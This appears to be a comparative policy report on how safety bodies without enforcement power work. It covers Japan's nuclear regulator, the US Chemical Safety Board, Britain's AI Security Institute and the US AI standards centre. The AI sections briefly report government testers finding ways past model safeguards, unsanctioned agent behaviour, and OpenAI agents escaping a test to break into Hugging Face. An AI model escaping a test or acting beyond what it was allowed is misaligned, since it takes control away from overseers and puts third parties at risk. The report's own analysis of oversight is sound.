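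In January the NRA also began checking whether other operators had done the same, according to WISE International (2026), an anti-nuclear group. These checks are useful, but a single round will not deter a company that applies five years from now.

The size of Chubu's understatement is still disputed. Yamanaka told parliament of a report that Chubu's figure for the shaking was 10 to 20% too low. Tatsumi objected that this range came from one case and was neither the average nor the maximum. When he asked for the supporting papers, NRA staff sent him a chart they had redrawn with AI to make it clearer. It contained unreadable characters, and a replacement showed acceleration instead of velocity, which the original had shown. Yamanaka apologised on 3 December, according to Shimbun Akahata's *公文書をＡＩで改変* (2026). The episode was minor compared with the fraud, but embarrassing for a regulator that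 was asking companies to look after their data.

### Slow reviews and pressure to restart

Companies and politicians in the governing party have complained for years that the NRA is too slow. The standard review period for a basic design is two years. The review of the Tomari 3 reactor on Hokkaido took twelve years, and the Hamaoka reviews had lasted more than ten when Chubu withdrew. Japan's 54 reactors supplied about 30% of its electricity before the disaster, and only 15 have restarted.

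The NRA usually replies that companies submit incomplete or unconvincing evidence. The Tsuruga and Hamaoka cases support this, since the applicants' own documents caused much of the trouble. Slow reviews also can't explain how the Hamaoka fraud started, because the lawyers traced it to 2012 at the latest, two years before Chubu first applied. They did find that management's reprimands over the delays may have contributed later, so a regulator that can impose costly delays also gives companies a stronger motive to cheat. Faster reviews or a higher chance of being caught would weaken that motive.

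Political pressure has come more from legislation than from interference in particular reviews. After 2012 the reactor law limited reactors to 40 years of operation, with one extension of up to 20 years if the NRA approved. In 2022 the government decided to relax this limit. That December, an anti-nuclear group obtained documents showing that NRA staff had met economy ministry officials several times about the change before the commissioners discussed it.

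The commissioners approved the matching safety rules in February 2023 by four votes to one. Akira Ishiwatari, the geologist who oversaw the earthquake reviews, voted against, saying that neither new science nor greater safety justified the change. Sugiyama voted in favour but complained that outside deadlines had rushed the discussion. Because the commission votes in public, outsiders could at least see these doubts.

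The NRA argues that how long the country uses a reactor is a question of energy policy, and that its own job is to check whether an ageing reactor is safe. It now reviews each reactor after 30 years and at least every ten years after that. This division of work is defensible, but it moved the legal limit on operating life from the safety law to a law that the economy ministry administers, and in February 2025 the government adopted a plan to make "maximum use" of nuclear power.

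Under the new arrangement, a company can extend the 60-year limit by the time lost to the NRA's reviews, but not by time lost through its own fault. Hamaoka is therefore unlikely to benefit, according to Jiji Press' *中部電、さらなる困難直面*. Unit 3 is already 39 years old and unit 4 is 33. Jiji Press' *New Chubu Electric Chief Vows to Prevent Data Fraud Recurrence* reported that Chubu's new president, Minoru Yasui, said in October that the company would consider reapplying once it had recalculated the earthquake risk and regained some trust. The NRA would then start the review from the beginning.

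## United States: the Chemical Safety Board and private firms

Japan's nuclear regulator can keep a private company's reactor shut until the company proves its case. The U.S. Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (the Board) investigates explosions, fires and toxic releases at private plants, but it cannot close them. It sends much of its advice directly to companies and trade associations, which may refuse it without replying.

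### What the Board can compel

Congress created the Board in the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990 because lawmakers thought existing agencies investigated major chemical accidents poorly. Lawmakers modelled it on the NTSB, according to the U.S. Senate's *Clean Air Act Amendments Legislative History*. The Board did not start work until January 1998, according to the compliance publisher J. J. Keller. It has five seats, fewer than 50 employees and a budget of about $14 million.

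The statute, reproduced in the Chemical Safety Board's *Legislative Authority*, requires the Board to investigate accidental releases that cause death, serious injury or substantial property damage, and to publish the probable cause. Its investigators may enter the site, inspect records, take samples and subpoena witnesses. They can also order companies that handle extremely hazardous substances to answer written questions by a deadline.

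The Board cannot fine a company or order it to change anything. Its one small rule-making power lets it require companies to report accidental releases, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can enforce that rule.

The EPA and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the workplace safety agency in the Labor Department, often investigate the same accidents as the Board, mainly to determine whether the company broke a rule. The Board can also look for causes the rules don't cover, former OSHA official Jordan Barab said in WTOP News' *Trump administration wants to close the watchdog investigating West Virginia’s chemical disasters* (2026). After a toxic release killed a worker at DuPont's plant in Belle, West Virginia, in 2010, the Board blamed deferred maintenance, poor planning and poor communication.

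### Agencies must answer, companies need not

When the Board sends a recommendation to the head of the EPA or the Secretary of Labor, the statute requires that official to reply in writing within 180 days. The official must say whether the agency will start writing a rule or issue orders, and give reasons for refusing any part of the recommendation or departing from its timetable.

The statute sets no such duty for companies, trade associations or state governments. The Chemical Safety Board tries to fill this gap with its own procedures. Under *Board Order 022*, the Board "expects" every recipient to send either a plan and a timetable or a refusal with reasons. If nothing arrives within 90 days, staff write again. After 270 days, they propose an unfavourable grade on a scale much like the NTSB's. The Board may also publicly criticise a recipient that fails to act. The Board's *FAQ Categories*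 page describes the recommendations as "not mandatory".

The Board could arguably order some companies, such as refineries, to explain what they have done about its recommendations, though not to carry them out. It can order written responses for the purpose of its statutory duties, which include recommending safety measures. But a court might decide that Congress meant the power only for investigations, and the Board's procedures for following up recommendations rely on letters, calls and visits.

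The agencies' legal duty to reply is also fairly weak. In September 2002 the Board asked OSHA to extend its hazardous-process rules to more of the dangers from reactive chemicals, which can release heat or gas violently. OSHA had still not replied on 4 April 2003, about two weeks after the 180-day deadline, according to EHS Today's *OSHA Misses Reactive Chemical Deadline*. In 2013, after a fertilizer explosion in West, Texas, Senator Barbara Boxer asked the EPA why it had not carried out recommendations from 2002. Its official essentially replied that the agency interpreted them differently, according to Safety+Health's *Sen. Boxer knocks EPA’s actions on CSB recommendations*.

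### How many recommendations remain open

The share of the Chemical Safety Board's recommendations that were still open fell from 24% in January 2017 to 11% in July 2026. In January 2017 the Board had issued 788 recommendations, of which 189 were open, according to an archived copy of its *Recent Recommendation Status Updates*. By July 2026 it had issued 1,047, of which 927 were closed and 120 open, according to the counter on its *News Release Sign Up* page.

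Some of the fall in the Board's backlog of open recommendations may not be progress, because the Board also closes recommendations when it concludes that the recipient will never act. Staff normally propose closing a recommendation as unacceptable if the recipient could have finished the work within five years and has not, although regulators and legislatures may get longer. The Board's count of closed recommendations combines these refusals with completed work, and companies with agencies, so it does not show how often either group accepts recommendations.

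The examples of individual decisions below come from the Chemical Safety Board's record of votes, the current edition of its *Recent Recommendation Status Updates*, and two posts, *Review* (2025) and *CSB Updated the Status of 6 Investigation Recommendations* (2026), on Chemical Facility Security News, a blog that follows the Board.

| Recipient | Investigation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Didion Milling, a Wisconsin corn miller | Dust explosion, 2017 | At least two recommendations closed as acceptable alternative action, September 2025 |
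| American Petroleum Institute, a trade association | Motiva acid tank explosion, 2001 | Closed as acceptable, April 2024 |
| American Petroleum Institute | Tank fire in Texas, 2019 | Closed with a favourable grade, May 2026 |
| State of Oklahoma | Gas well blowout, 2018 | Open, graded unacceptable or no response, April 2024 |
| Nippon Steel North America | Board's report of August 2026 | Open; the Board wants a company-wide programme of safety audits |

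The Motiva recommendation took more than twenty years to close, even though the Board was satisfied in the end.

### Texas City

On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, overfilled a distillation tower. Flammable liquid poured from a vent stack and formed a vapour cloud, which exploded. The blast killed 15 people in or near office trailers that BP had placed close to the unit, and injured 180 others.

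That August, long before it finished investigating, the Board issued its first urgent recommendation. It asked BP's directors to commission an independent panel on safety oversight and culture at the company's five American refineries. BP agreed, and in October it announced a panel led by James Baker, a former Secretary of State.

The panel's report, published in January 2007, found that BP had paid close attention to injuries from accidents such as slips and falls but too little to process safety, which means preventing fires, explosions and releases. BP promised to carry out the panel's ten recommendations and appointed an outside expert to monitor its progress for five years. The panel was a success for non-binding advice, because the Board could not have ordered BP to pay for a critical report on itself.

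BP was slower to repair the refinery. In 2009 OSHA proposed a penalty of about $87 million, alleging that BP had left hazards uncorrected despite a 2005 settlement with the agency. BP disputed this but agreed the next year to pay about $50 million over those hazards. The Board's advice led to the review, but much of the pressure to finish the repairs came from OSHA, which could impose penalties.

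The Board also wanted other companies to stop putting trailers near dangerous equipment. It asked the American Petroleum Institute for new guidance, which the institute published in 2007.

### Combustible dust

Fine dust from sugar, flour, wood, plastic and many metals can explode when it hangs in the air. A small first explosion often shakes settled dust off beams and pipes, and this dust fuels a much larger second explosion. Regular cleaning and well-designed dust collectors remove most of the danger.

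After three dust explosions killed 14 workers in 2003, the Board studied the hazard across American industry. It counted 281 dust fires and explosions between 1980 and 2005, which killed 119 people. In November 2006 it asked OSHA to issue a standard for combustible dust in general industry. Fifteen months later, dust exploded at the Imperial Sugar refinery in Georgia and killed 14 people.

In 2008 the House of Representatives passed a bill to force OSHA to write a general dust standard, but the Senate did not pass it. The Board repeated its request for a standard in its 2009 report on Imperial Sugar, and OSHA began work on a rule that year. The Board later voted unanimously to make the dust standard the first item on its list of most wanted safety improvements, according to Safety+Health. OSHA dropped the rule from its agenda in 2017 and has not issued a general standard.

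OSHA has some good reasons for caution. A single dust standard would have to suit both furniture workshops and aluminium plants, and OSHA must show that its requirements are feasible for the industries they cover. Writing a safety standard has typically taken the agency more than seven years, but it has had nearly twenty, which is long enough for even a difficult rule. It has run an inspection programme for dust since 2007 and can cite companies under more general rules. But inspectors can visit only a small share of plants, and with a specific standard the others would know what to do without waiting for an inspection.

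Didion Milling acted on the Board's recommendations sooner than OSHA did, although OSHA was the one with a legal duty to reply. An explosion at Didion's mill killed five workers in May 2017, and by September 2025 the company had satisfied the Board on at least two recommendations.

### Why companies accept advice they could refuse

Publicity probably influenced BP. The deaths had already put the company in the news, and the Board publicly addressed its directors with a request that was easy to understand. Publicity also helped to start OSHA's work on dust after the Imperial Sugar explosion, but the attention faded before the agency finished. Publicity puts little pressure on the thousands of smaller plants that have dust on their beams and have never had an explosion.

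The accident also cost BP more than $1.5 billion, much of it in compensation, and one victim's daughter made the release of internal documents part of her settlement. But lawsuits give the Board's advice little direct force, because the statute bars the use of the Board's findings and recommendations in damages suits over the accident. The bar does not mention a company's reply to the Board, so a written refusal might still be awkward for the company in court after a second accident.

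It is hard to know how much credit the Board deserves for any improvement at Didion, because a criminal case had already given the company strong reasons to improve. In 2023, before the Board published its final report, Didion pleaded guilty to falsifying records and agreed to pay more than $10 million to victims.

Insurers can, in principle, charge a dangerous plant more or refuse to cover it. Pressure from insurers does not explain what BP did, since BP largely insured itself against big losses. Insurers also have to recognize the danger, and the Board's 2006 study of combustible dust found that their inspectors had failed to do so at plants that later exploded.

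The Board's procedures treat industry standards as a main target for recommendations, along with national laws and regulations, because one recommendation to change a standard can reach many firms. The petroleum institute's guidance on trailers is an example. The National Fire Protection Association had written standards on dust before the explosions of 2003, but they were voluntary wherever a state or local authority had not adopted them. Some of the plants that exploded had not followed them.

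Fear of a regulator seems to matter most. BP accepted the Board's request while OSHA was investigating the company, and in September 2005, a month before it announced the panel, it agreed to pay OSHA a penalty of about $21 million. The threat of a new dust rule largely disappeared in 2017, so companies had less reason to make changes in advance. The two cases suggest that firms follow the Board's advice most readily after an accident has exposed them to other costs, although two cases are too few to separate the effects of these pressures.

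### The attempts to close the Board

President Trump proposed ending the Board's funding in each budget of his first term, arguing that its focus on regulation had "frustrated both regulators and industry" (Insurance Journal, 2022), but Congress kept funding it. His administration tried again in 2025, proposing $0 for fiscal year 2026 and $844,145 from an emergency fund to cover closing costs (Mondaq, *President’s FY 2026 Budget Requests Would Eliminate CSB, Reorganize CPSC*). *Trump revives efforts to kill Chemical Safety Board* (Borst, 2025) reported that a budget supplement would have had the Board "permanently cancelled" by the end of September 2026.

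Congress instead approved $14 million for the Board in January 2026, by 397 votes to 28 in the House and 82 to 15 in the Senate (Safety+Health, *Congress approves bill that includes Chemical Safety Board funding*). The President signed the bill (King & Spalding, *Chemical Safety Board Retains Funding in FY 2026 Budget*, 2026). A few months later, his budget for fiscal 2027 again proposed to eliminate the Board. The White House argued that the Board "duplicates more than adequate capabilities" at the EPA and OSHA (Safety+Health, *Trump administration wants to cut OSHA and MSHA budgets*).

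There is some duplication, and the statute tells the Board to limit it through an agreement with OSHA. But an agency that investigates mainly to find violations may overlook a hazard that breaks no rule, and it is unlikely to criticize itself for not having written one. The Board spent years publicly asking OSHA for a dust standard, and OSHA would probably not have put that pressure on itself. The claim about industry is also doubtful, since the American Chemistry Council, which represents chemical companies, said it was lobbying to keep the Board, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Threatens Key OSHA Ally With Plan for Chemical Safety Cuts*.

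House appropriators proposed $8.2 million for the Chemical Safety Board for 2027, a cut of more than 41%, according to Safety+Health. On 26 May 2026, a chemical tank failed at the Nippon Dynawave Packaging mill in Longview, Washington, and killed 11 people. The Board opened an investigation within a day, according to Chemical Processing's *Congress Considers Drastic Budget Cuts to Chemical Safety Board*. On 3 June, the House Appropriations Committee restored the full $14 million through an amendment by the local representative, according to her office's *Gluesenkamp Perez Secures Full Funding for Federal Agency Investigating Mill Incident* (2026).

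The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its own version of the bill on 12 November. Congress had passed none of its regular 2027 spending bills when the fiscal year began in October. A stopgap law keeps military construction, and presumably the Board, at roughly the previous year's funding until 11 December, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request*.

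The Board is also short of members. Since Catherine Sandoval resigned in July 2025, it has had only two, chair Steve Owens and Sylvia Johnson. The EPA Office of Inspector General (2026), which also audits the Board, listed the vacancies as one of the Board's two main management challenges. The two members have continued to vote on recommendations. The statute that created the Board sets no quorum, although *Safety+Health* has described three members as one. The nuclear weapons safety board's statute does set a quorum, so that board cannot keep voting when it has too few members.

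Both members' terms end in February 2027, according to Safety+Health's *Inspector general says vacant seats may hinder Chemical Safety Board’s effectiveness*. The Board can issue or close a recommendation only by a vote of its members. If both leave before the Senate confirms anyone else, the Board could be unable to make recommendations on the Longview disaster, even with its full budget.

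## United Kingdom: the AI Security Institute and AI developers

Britain's AI Security Institute tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, often before their release. It cannot enter a company's premises or demand documents, as the U.S. Chemical Safety Board can after an explosion, although the Board cannot order a company to change anything. The Institute can test a model only when the company that trained it agrees to share it, and in September 2026 the American developer Anthropic withheld one. Later that month the White House asked Anthropic and its rival OpenAI to keep new models from the Institute until American officials had tested them.

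### A research body inside a government department

Ministers set up the AI Security Institute in 2023 as a directorate of the science department, without a statute of its own. It has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. It studies how far AI models could help with cyber attacks, whether their safeguards stop misuse, and whether AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, could evade human control.

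Farrell reported in *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) that the Institute offers technical experts double the usual civil service salary by counting their pay as research spending. Paying for expertise is sensible, since parliamentary investigators in Japan thought that nuclear companies had captured their regulators partly by knowing more than the regulators did. But many of the people who understand AI models learned about them at the companies that develop them. The Institute's chief scientist and its research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford University.

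The Institute has little formal independence from ministers. No statute protects its director, its budget or its publications, and ministers can change its remit without asking Parliament. They did so in February 2025, when they changed its name from the AI Safety Institute and focused its work on crime and national security.

It is unclear to outsiders which ministry the AI Security Institute now belongs to. The science department no longer exists, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*, but the Institute's website still listed it as the parent department at the end of November 2026. The Cabinet Office answered journalists' questions about the Institute in September.

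The Institute has also shared senior staff with Downing Street. Until the end of September 2026, Jade Leung was both its chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's adviser on AI. In the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, thanked her for building the Institute and for establishing "AI Growth Zones", areas where the government encourages data centres. She was helping both to test AI and to promote it. Japan's economy ministry combined similar roles for nuclear power before Fukushima, although the British government does not own or run the AI models.

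Farrell counts the Institute's closeness to power as an advantage, and it does help the Institute get the government's attention. On 29 November 2026, its directors warned in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though they stressed that they were highly uncertain about this. They also wrote that current safety techniques have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Burnham quoted the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day and had it published that afternoon.

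The letter was blunt, but Burnham wanted people to read it because he was about to call for an international agreement on AI. A harder test of the Institute's independence would be a finding that embarrassed the government, such as a serious flaw in the model of a company that had just promised to invest in Britain. No law would require ministers to let the Institute publish such a finding.

### What the agreements allow

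At a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, leading developers agreed in principle to government testing. The major developers now give the Institute their models before deployment under voluntary agreements, according to The Indian Express. The Institute also gets what it calls "privileged access" to how the companies develop their models.

The Institute cannot demand a model that a developer has not offered, delay a release while it finishes testing, or require a repair. Developers do not have to reply formally to its findings, so it has less legal standing than the Irish rail investigators or the American transportation safety board, whose recommendations recipients must at least answer. It can publish findings and advise ministers, but ministers have no power to stop a release based on those findings. In a speech on 12 October 2026, Narayan asked developers not to release a system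 if they could not adequately control its risks.

### From a test to a release

A developer usually gives the Institute an early version of a model, and the Institute's staff test it and report their findings privately. The developer can then retrain the model, strengthen the filters around it, restrict who may use it or release it unchanged. The developer may summarise the tests in the safety report it publishes with the model, and the Institute may publish its own account.

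Developers have changed their safeguards after these tests. In September 2025 OpenAI wrote that the Institute had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in the safeguards against biological misuse of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. Some of the reports led to engineering fixes, and others to changes in how OpenAI enforced its policies or trained its filters. The same month, Anthropic said that British and American government testers had found a general way around the safeguards on its Claude models, and that it had restructured the safeguards instead of patching that one weakness.

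Both companies have an interest in looking responsive, and they chose which findings to describe. Their accounts are still specific enough to be good evidence that the Institute finds faults the developers had missed and that developers fix some of them. But improving a filter is a much smaller sacrifice for a developer than postponing a launch, and neither company described postponing a launch at the Institute's request.

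GPT-5 is the closest example of a model released with an unresolved finding. OpenAI disclosed in its August 2025 safety report that the Institute had found several ways past the model's own refusals, one of which also got past every other layer of protection. OpenAI accepted this finding but was still fixing the weakness when it released the model and the report. It argued that anyone developing such an attack in practice would have set off many warnings and lost their account.

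Outsiders cannot tell from the public record whether a developer has ever rejected one of the Institute's findings and released the model anyway. There is no register of findings and replies like the one the US National Transportation Safety Board keeps, so a refusal would stay unknown unless the developer or the Institute disclosed it. The lack of known refusals is therefore weak evidence that developers always comply.

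Some of the Institute's findings are more useful to the government than to the developer. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Within six days the Institute published test results showing that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a corporate network. Two days later the government wrote an open letter to business leaders about the risk. The tests helped the government warn businesses, but Anthropic had already decided not to release the model publicly and had given it to selected American companies so that they could repair their systems. The tests are therefore not evidence that the Institute persuaded Anthropic to hold the model back.

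Developers can also slow down for reasons of their own. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was delaying the next stage of its latest model by six weeks to strengthen its safety, the Associated Press reported in *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (WSOC-TV). Burnham had pressed him about the risks in a call two days earlier, but the report does not connect the delay to that call or to any test by the Institute.

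### The access dispute of 2026

Anthropic shared Mythos Preview with the Institute in April, but in June the American government imposed export controls that barred foreigners from using two later Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic responded by switching the models off for everyone, days after releasing them, according to iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*. Security specialists objected in an open letter that the controls took good tools away from defenders. The controls were temporary, and the Institute later published findings about unsanctioned behaviour by agents running on Mythos 5.

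On 1 September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1, with relaxed safeguards, for approved partners only. It gave the model to similar American organisations but did not let the Institute test it before the launch. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* called this the first time Anthropic had left the Institute out of its pre-release tests. Anthropic did not explain the decision to ITPro. British officials worried about a "wider protectionist shift" among American companies. The Cabinet Office replied that the Institute still worked closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release the previous week.

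The Institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the lack of access in a letter to Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee. He wrote that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had the model. Anthropic said much the same in its own announcement, and added that it was working with the American government to give more partners access (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

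On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share their new models with the Institute until American authorities had tested them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) traced the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior American official gave Politico two reasons: the companies are American, and the government wants to make sure its own systems are secure before partners get the models. The official also said this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". A British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg the next day.

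If the official was right about the policy, the policy did not necessarily shut the Institute out. Astra could have gone to American testers first and then to British ones before its release. But suppose a developer finishes a model four weeks before launch, and the American review takes three and a half. The Institute would have a few days for work that might need weeks, and the developer would have almost no time to fix any problems it found. After release, the Institute could presumably use the model like any other customer, but attackers could use it too.

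On 12 October Narayan said that the Institute was evaluating "the latest generation of models", including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Infosecurity Magazine reported that testing had resumed, and ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reported that the Institute once again had major American models before their release. But Narayan did not name all the models, and Google was not one of the two companies in the reported White House request. Ministers had never confirmed that the Institute had lost access to anything beyond Mythos 5.1. Narayan's statement is good evidence that the Institute was testing new American models again, but it does not show that Anthropic had handed over Mythos 5.1 or that the White House had withdrawn its request.

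Narayan did not claim to have settled the matter for good. He warned that a country that depends on other people's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", though The Indian Express also reported that he was very confident of future access after conversations with the Americans.

The dispute suggests that the Institute needs the consent of both the American government and the developer, and that either can withdraw it without a hearing. The U.S. Department of Energy must at least tell Congress when it withholds information from its nuclear safety board, but Anthropic had no comparable duty to Parliament. Members of Parliament learned about Mythos 5.1 from a newspaper and from a letter by the Institute's director.

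A legal right to test models would have been of limited help, since the department has turned down the nuclear safety board's requests despite the board's statutory right of access. A British right would also have to bind companies whose models and headquarters are mostly in another country, possibly against the instructions of that country's government. Britain could forbid the sale of an untested model, but its hospitals and businesses would go without it while other countries used it.

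### The case for voluntary testing

The government defends the voluntary arrangement by arguing that cooperation works. The Institute has tested most of the important models without compelling anyone, and it published its results on Mythos Preview faster than most regulators could have arranged an inspection. A developer that trusts the testers may also give them more than a law would require, whereas a company dealing with a regulator might hand over only what its lawyers thought necessary. While the Institute was testing GPT-5, OpenAI let it see prototype safeguards and internal documents, which made weaknesses easier to find.

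Dependence on foreign technology is another reason for caution. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI finding that developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the European Union, compared with the United States. Smith blames regulatory friction. But Britain had no law on testing advanced models, so such a law cannot explain the British delays, though regulation may well explain some of the gap between Britain and the EU.

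The Cabinet Office also says that AI risks cross borders and no country can deal with them alone. That is true, and it is a reason to share findings with allies. It is less clearly a reason to let developers decide whether to give access, since a country with a right to test could share more.

The Institute could keep the benefits of cooperation even if part of the arrangement were compulsory. Parliament could require a developer to supply a model and leave prototypes, internal documents and joint research to agreement. The government's arguments for voluntary cooperation are strong for those other forms of help. They are weak for access to the model, because the Institute would lose little goodwill if the law required something developers say they already do. The serious difficulty is whether Britain could enforce such a requirement against an American company.

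### Promises to legislate

Labour came to power in July 2024 after promising binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. The King's Speech that month, which sets out a government's legislative plans, said ministers would seek to establish "appropriate legislation". That November the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said he would make the voluntary agreements legally binding and turn the Institute into a body at arm's length from government. These changes would have dealt with the Institute's lack of powers and its closeness to ministers. The government postponed the bill in 2025 and has not introduced it.

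The question came up again after OpenAI's agents escaped a test in July 2026 and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked in a letter to Narayan dated 4 September whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient or the government was considering new legal requirements (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). She also objected that Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the Prime Minister, would take a lobbying job at Anthropic while still chairing a public body that funds AI research.

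In his October speech Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary". He proposed to amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill rather than revive the AI bill. The government had introduced the cyber bill on 12 November 2025, according to *A New Cyber Order* (Arzuaga, 2026), and it was already before the House of Lords.

That Bill updates rules from 2018 on the security of essential services such as energy, water and health, and extends them to data centres and companies that manage other firms' IT. A regulated organisation would have to report a serious incident within 24 hours of becoming aware of it and send a fuller report within 72 hours. The government would also gain the power to bring "critical suppliers" under the rules.

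At first, the government planned only to "explore" strengthening the Bill and to look at how organisations could report near misses, according to *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026), a summary by the law firm HSF Kramer. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, objected that there was "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". She added that even incident reporting might apply only to the victims of an AI incident, such as a hospital or a water company.

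A week later, on 19 October, the government proposed a clause. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, it is meant to help the government understand how AI security incidents happen and stop them from happening again, with the details to follow in secondary legislation after the government consults industry.

Commentators disagree about how far the clause reaches. Smith thinks it would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, make them run their own tests and penalise them if they refuse. On this reading, the developer of an AI model used by an energy company could count as a critical supplier. Miller, who works for a company that monitors AI agents, reads the clause more narrowly in *Cyber security*, as a power to gather information when "loss of oversight or control" of an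 AI agent causes an incident. He complains that reporting a near miss would remain voluntary.

The narrow reading fits the government's stated purpose better, but the secondary legislation will matter a good deal. When Onwurah asked the minister in the Commons for an example of what the clause would cover, he could not give one and said he might have to write to her, which is not a good sign. Even on Smith's reading, ministers would hold the power, and it would apply through essential services and their suppliers. The Institute would not gain a general right to test a model before its release.

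Some members of the Lords wanted to go further. Lord Tarassenko proposed three amendments on statutory powers for the Institute. Lord Clement-Jones proposed a "kill switch" that would let the state intervene if an AI model malfunctioned or someone used it as a weapon. The government resisted the kill switch, arguing that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off", according to Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*. The government also rejected a proposal for a single cyber regulator.

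The Bill had not become law at the start of December 2026. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the Lords were due to consider the Commons' changes on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). Both houses must agree on the text before the Bill can pass.

In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 10 Downing Street's account of Burnham's evidence to the parliamentary committee on 30 November, the government promised to pass the Bill. It also promised an amendment committing it to review whether the new rules should cover government services. Burnham wants other countries to agree that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage the risks of AI. In the UK, he asked the companies to be transparent and offered them the Institute's help in evaluating their models, but they can decline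 that help.

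## United States: the AI standards centre and the White House

The American counterpart to Britain's AI Security Institute is a small centre in the Commerce Department that has had three names since 2023. It too can test a model before release only if the developer agrees. In 2026 White House officials told it to stop publishing its assessments, and its staff began reporting informally to a White House office. Meanwhile, security agencies designed a separate system for testing how well AI models can hack, and the government has kept most of that system secret.

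### Three names and two jobs

The Biden administration created the US AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards. The institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, according to the EA Crux Project's wiki page *US AI Safety Institute*. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. At the time, the Commerce Department complained of regulation "under the guise of national security", as quoted in ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security*.

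The latest name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, follows an executive order that, according to ExecutiveGov, told agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in their official communications.

NIST's page on the centre, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*, describes it as industry's main government contact for testing. The centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of dangers such as cyber attacks and biological or chemical weapons. It is also supposed to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". Slides from March 2026 (NIST, 2026) list helping the whole American economy to adopt AI among the centre's focus areas.

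These jobs can conflict. If the centre found a serious flaw in a leading American model and published it, foreign regulators would have a good reason to restrict the model. The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, published in November 2026.

### Lost directors and missing reports

In April 2026 the White House asked the centre's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign days after he started. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal article republished by the Hindustan Times, reports that some officials thought the reason was the administration's feud with Anthropic. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has also been acting director since then. The centre doesn't need a quorum, so it can keep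 working without a permanent director, whereas the nuclear weapons safety board could not work when it had too few members. But an acting director who also runs the rest of NIST has less time to defend the centre.

White House officials also told the centre to take down an announcement that it would work with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company. In June, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told the centre to stop publishing model assessments while the government carried out a new executive order on AI testing, but it continued to evaluate models internally. A White House spokeswoman replied that many agencies were contributing to the President's AI agenda and that "the entire administration is working closely together".

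The halt was only partial, and on 17 July the centre released NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), on a Chinese model that anyone can download. The centre judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable model of that kind at its release. It also found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed help with developing cyber attacks and blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than those of the American models used for comparison.

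This information was useful to anyone considering GLM-5.2, and the administration had little reason to suppress it. Publishing a similar account of an American model's weaknesses would have taken more independence. In August members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped, and in November AP still described the centre as having stopped publishing its research.

Some secrecy is sensible, because a detailed report on how a model breaks into networks could help an attacker. But NIST's summary of the GLM-5.2 results describes the model's weaknesses without explaining how to exploit them, and the centre could publish the same kind of summary for American models. The government's highway safety agency already does something comparable for cars. It crash-tests them, publishes the data and sets national standards.

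### The secret tests of hacking ability

The executive order President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 gave the lead to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). They first had to develop a classified method for measuring a model's cyber capabilities and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director sets this threshold in consultation with other security officials, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. The agencies then had to design a framework under which developers may give the government a covered model up to 30 days early.

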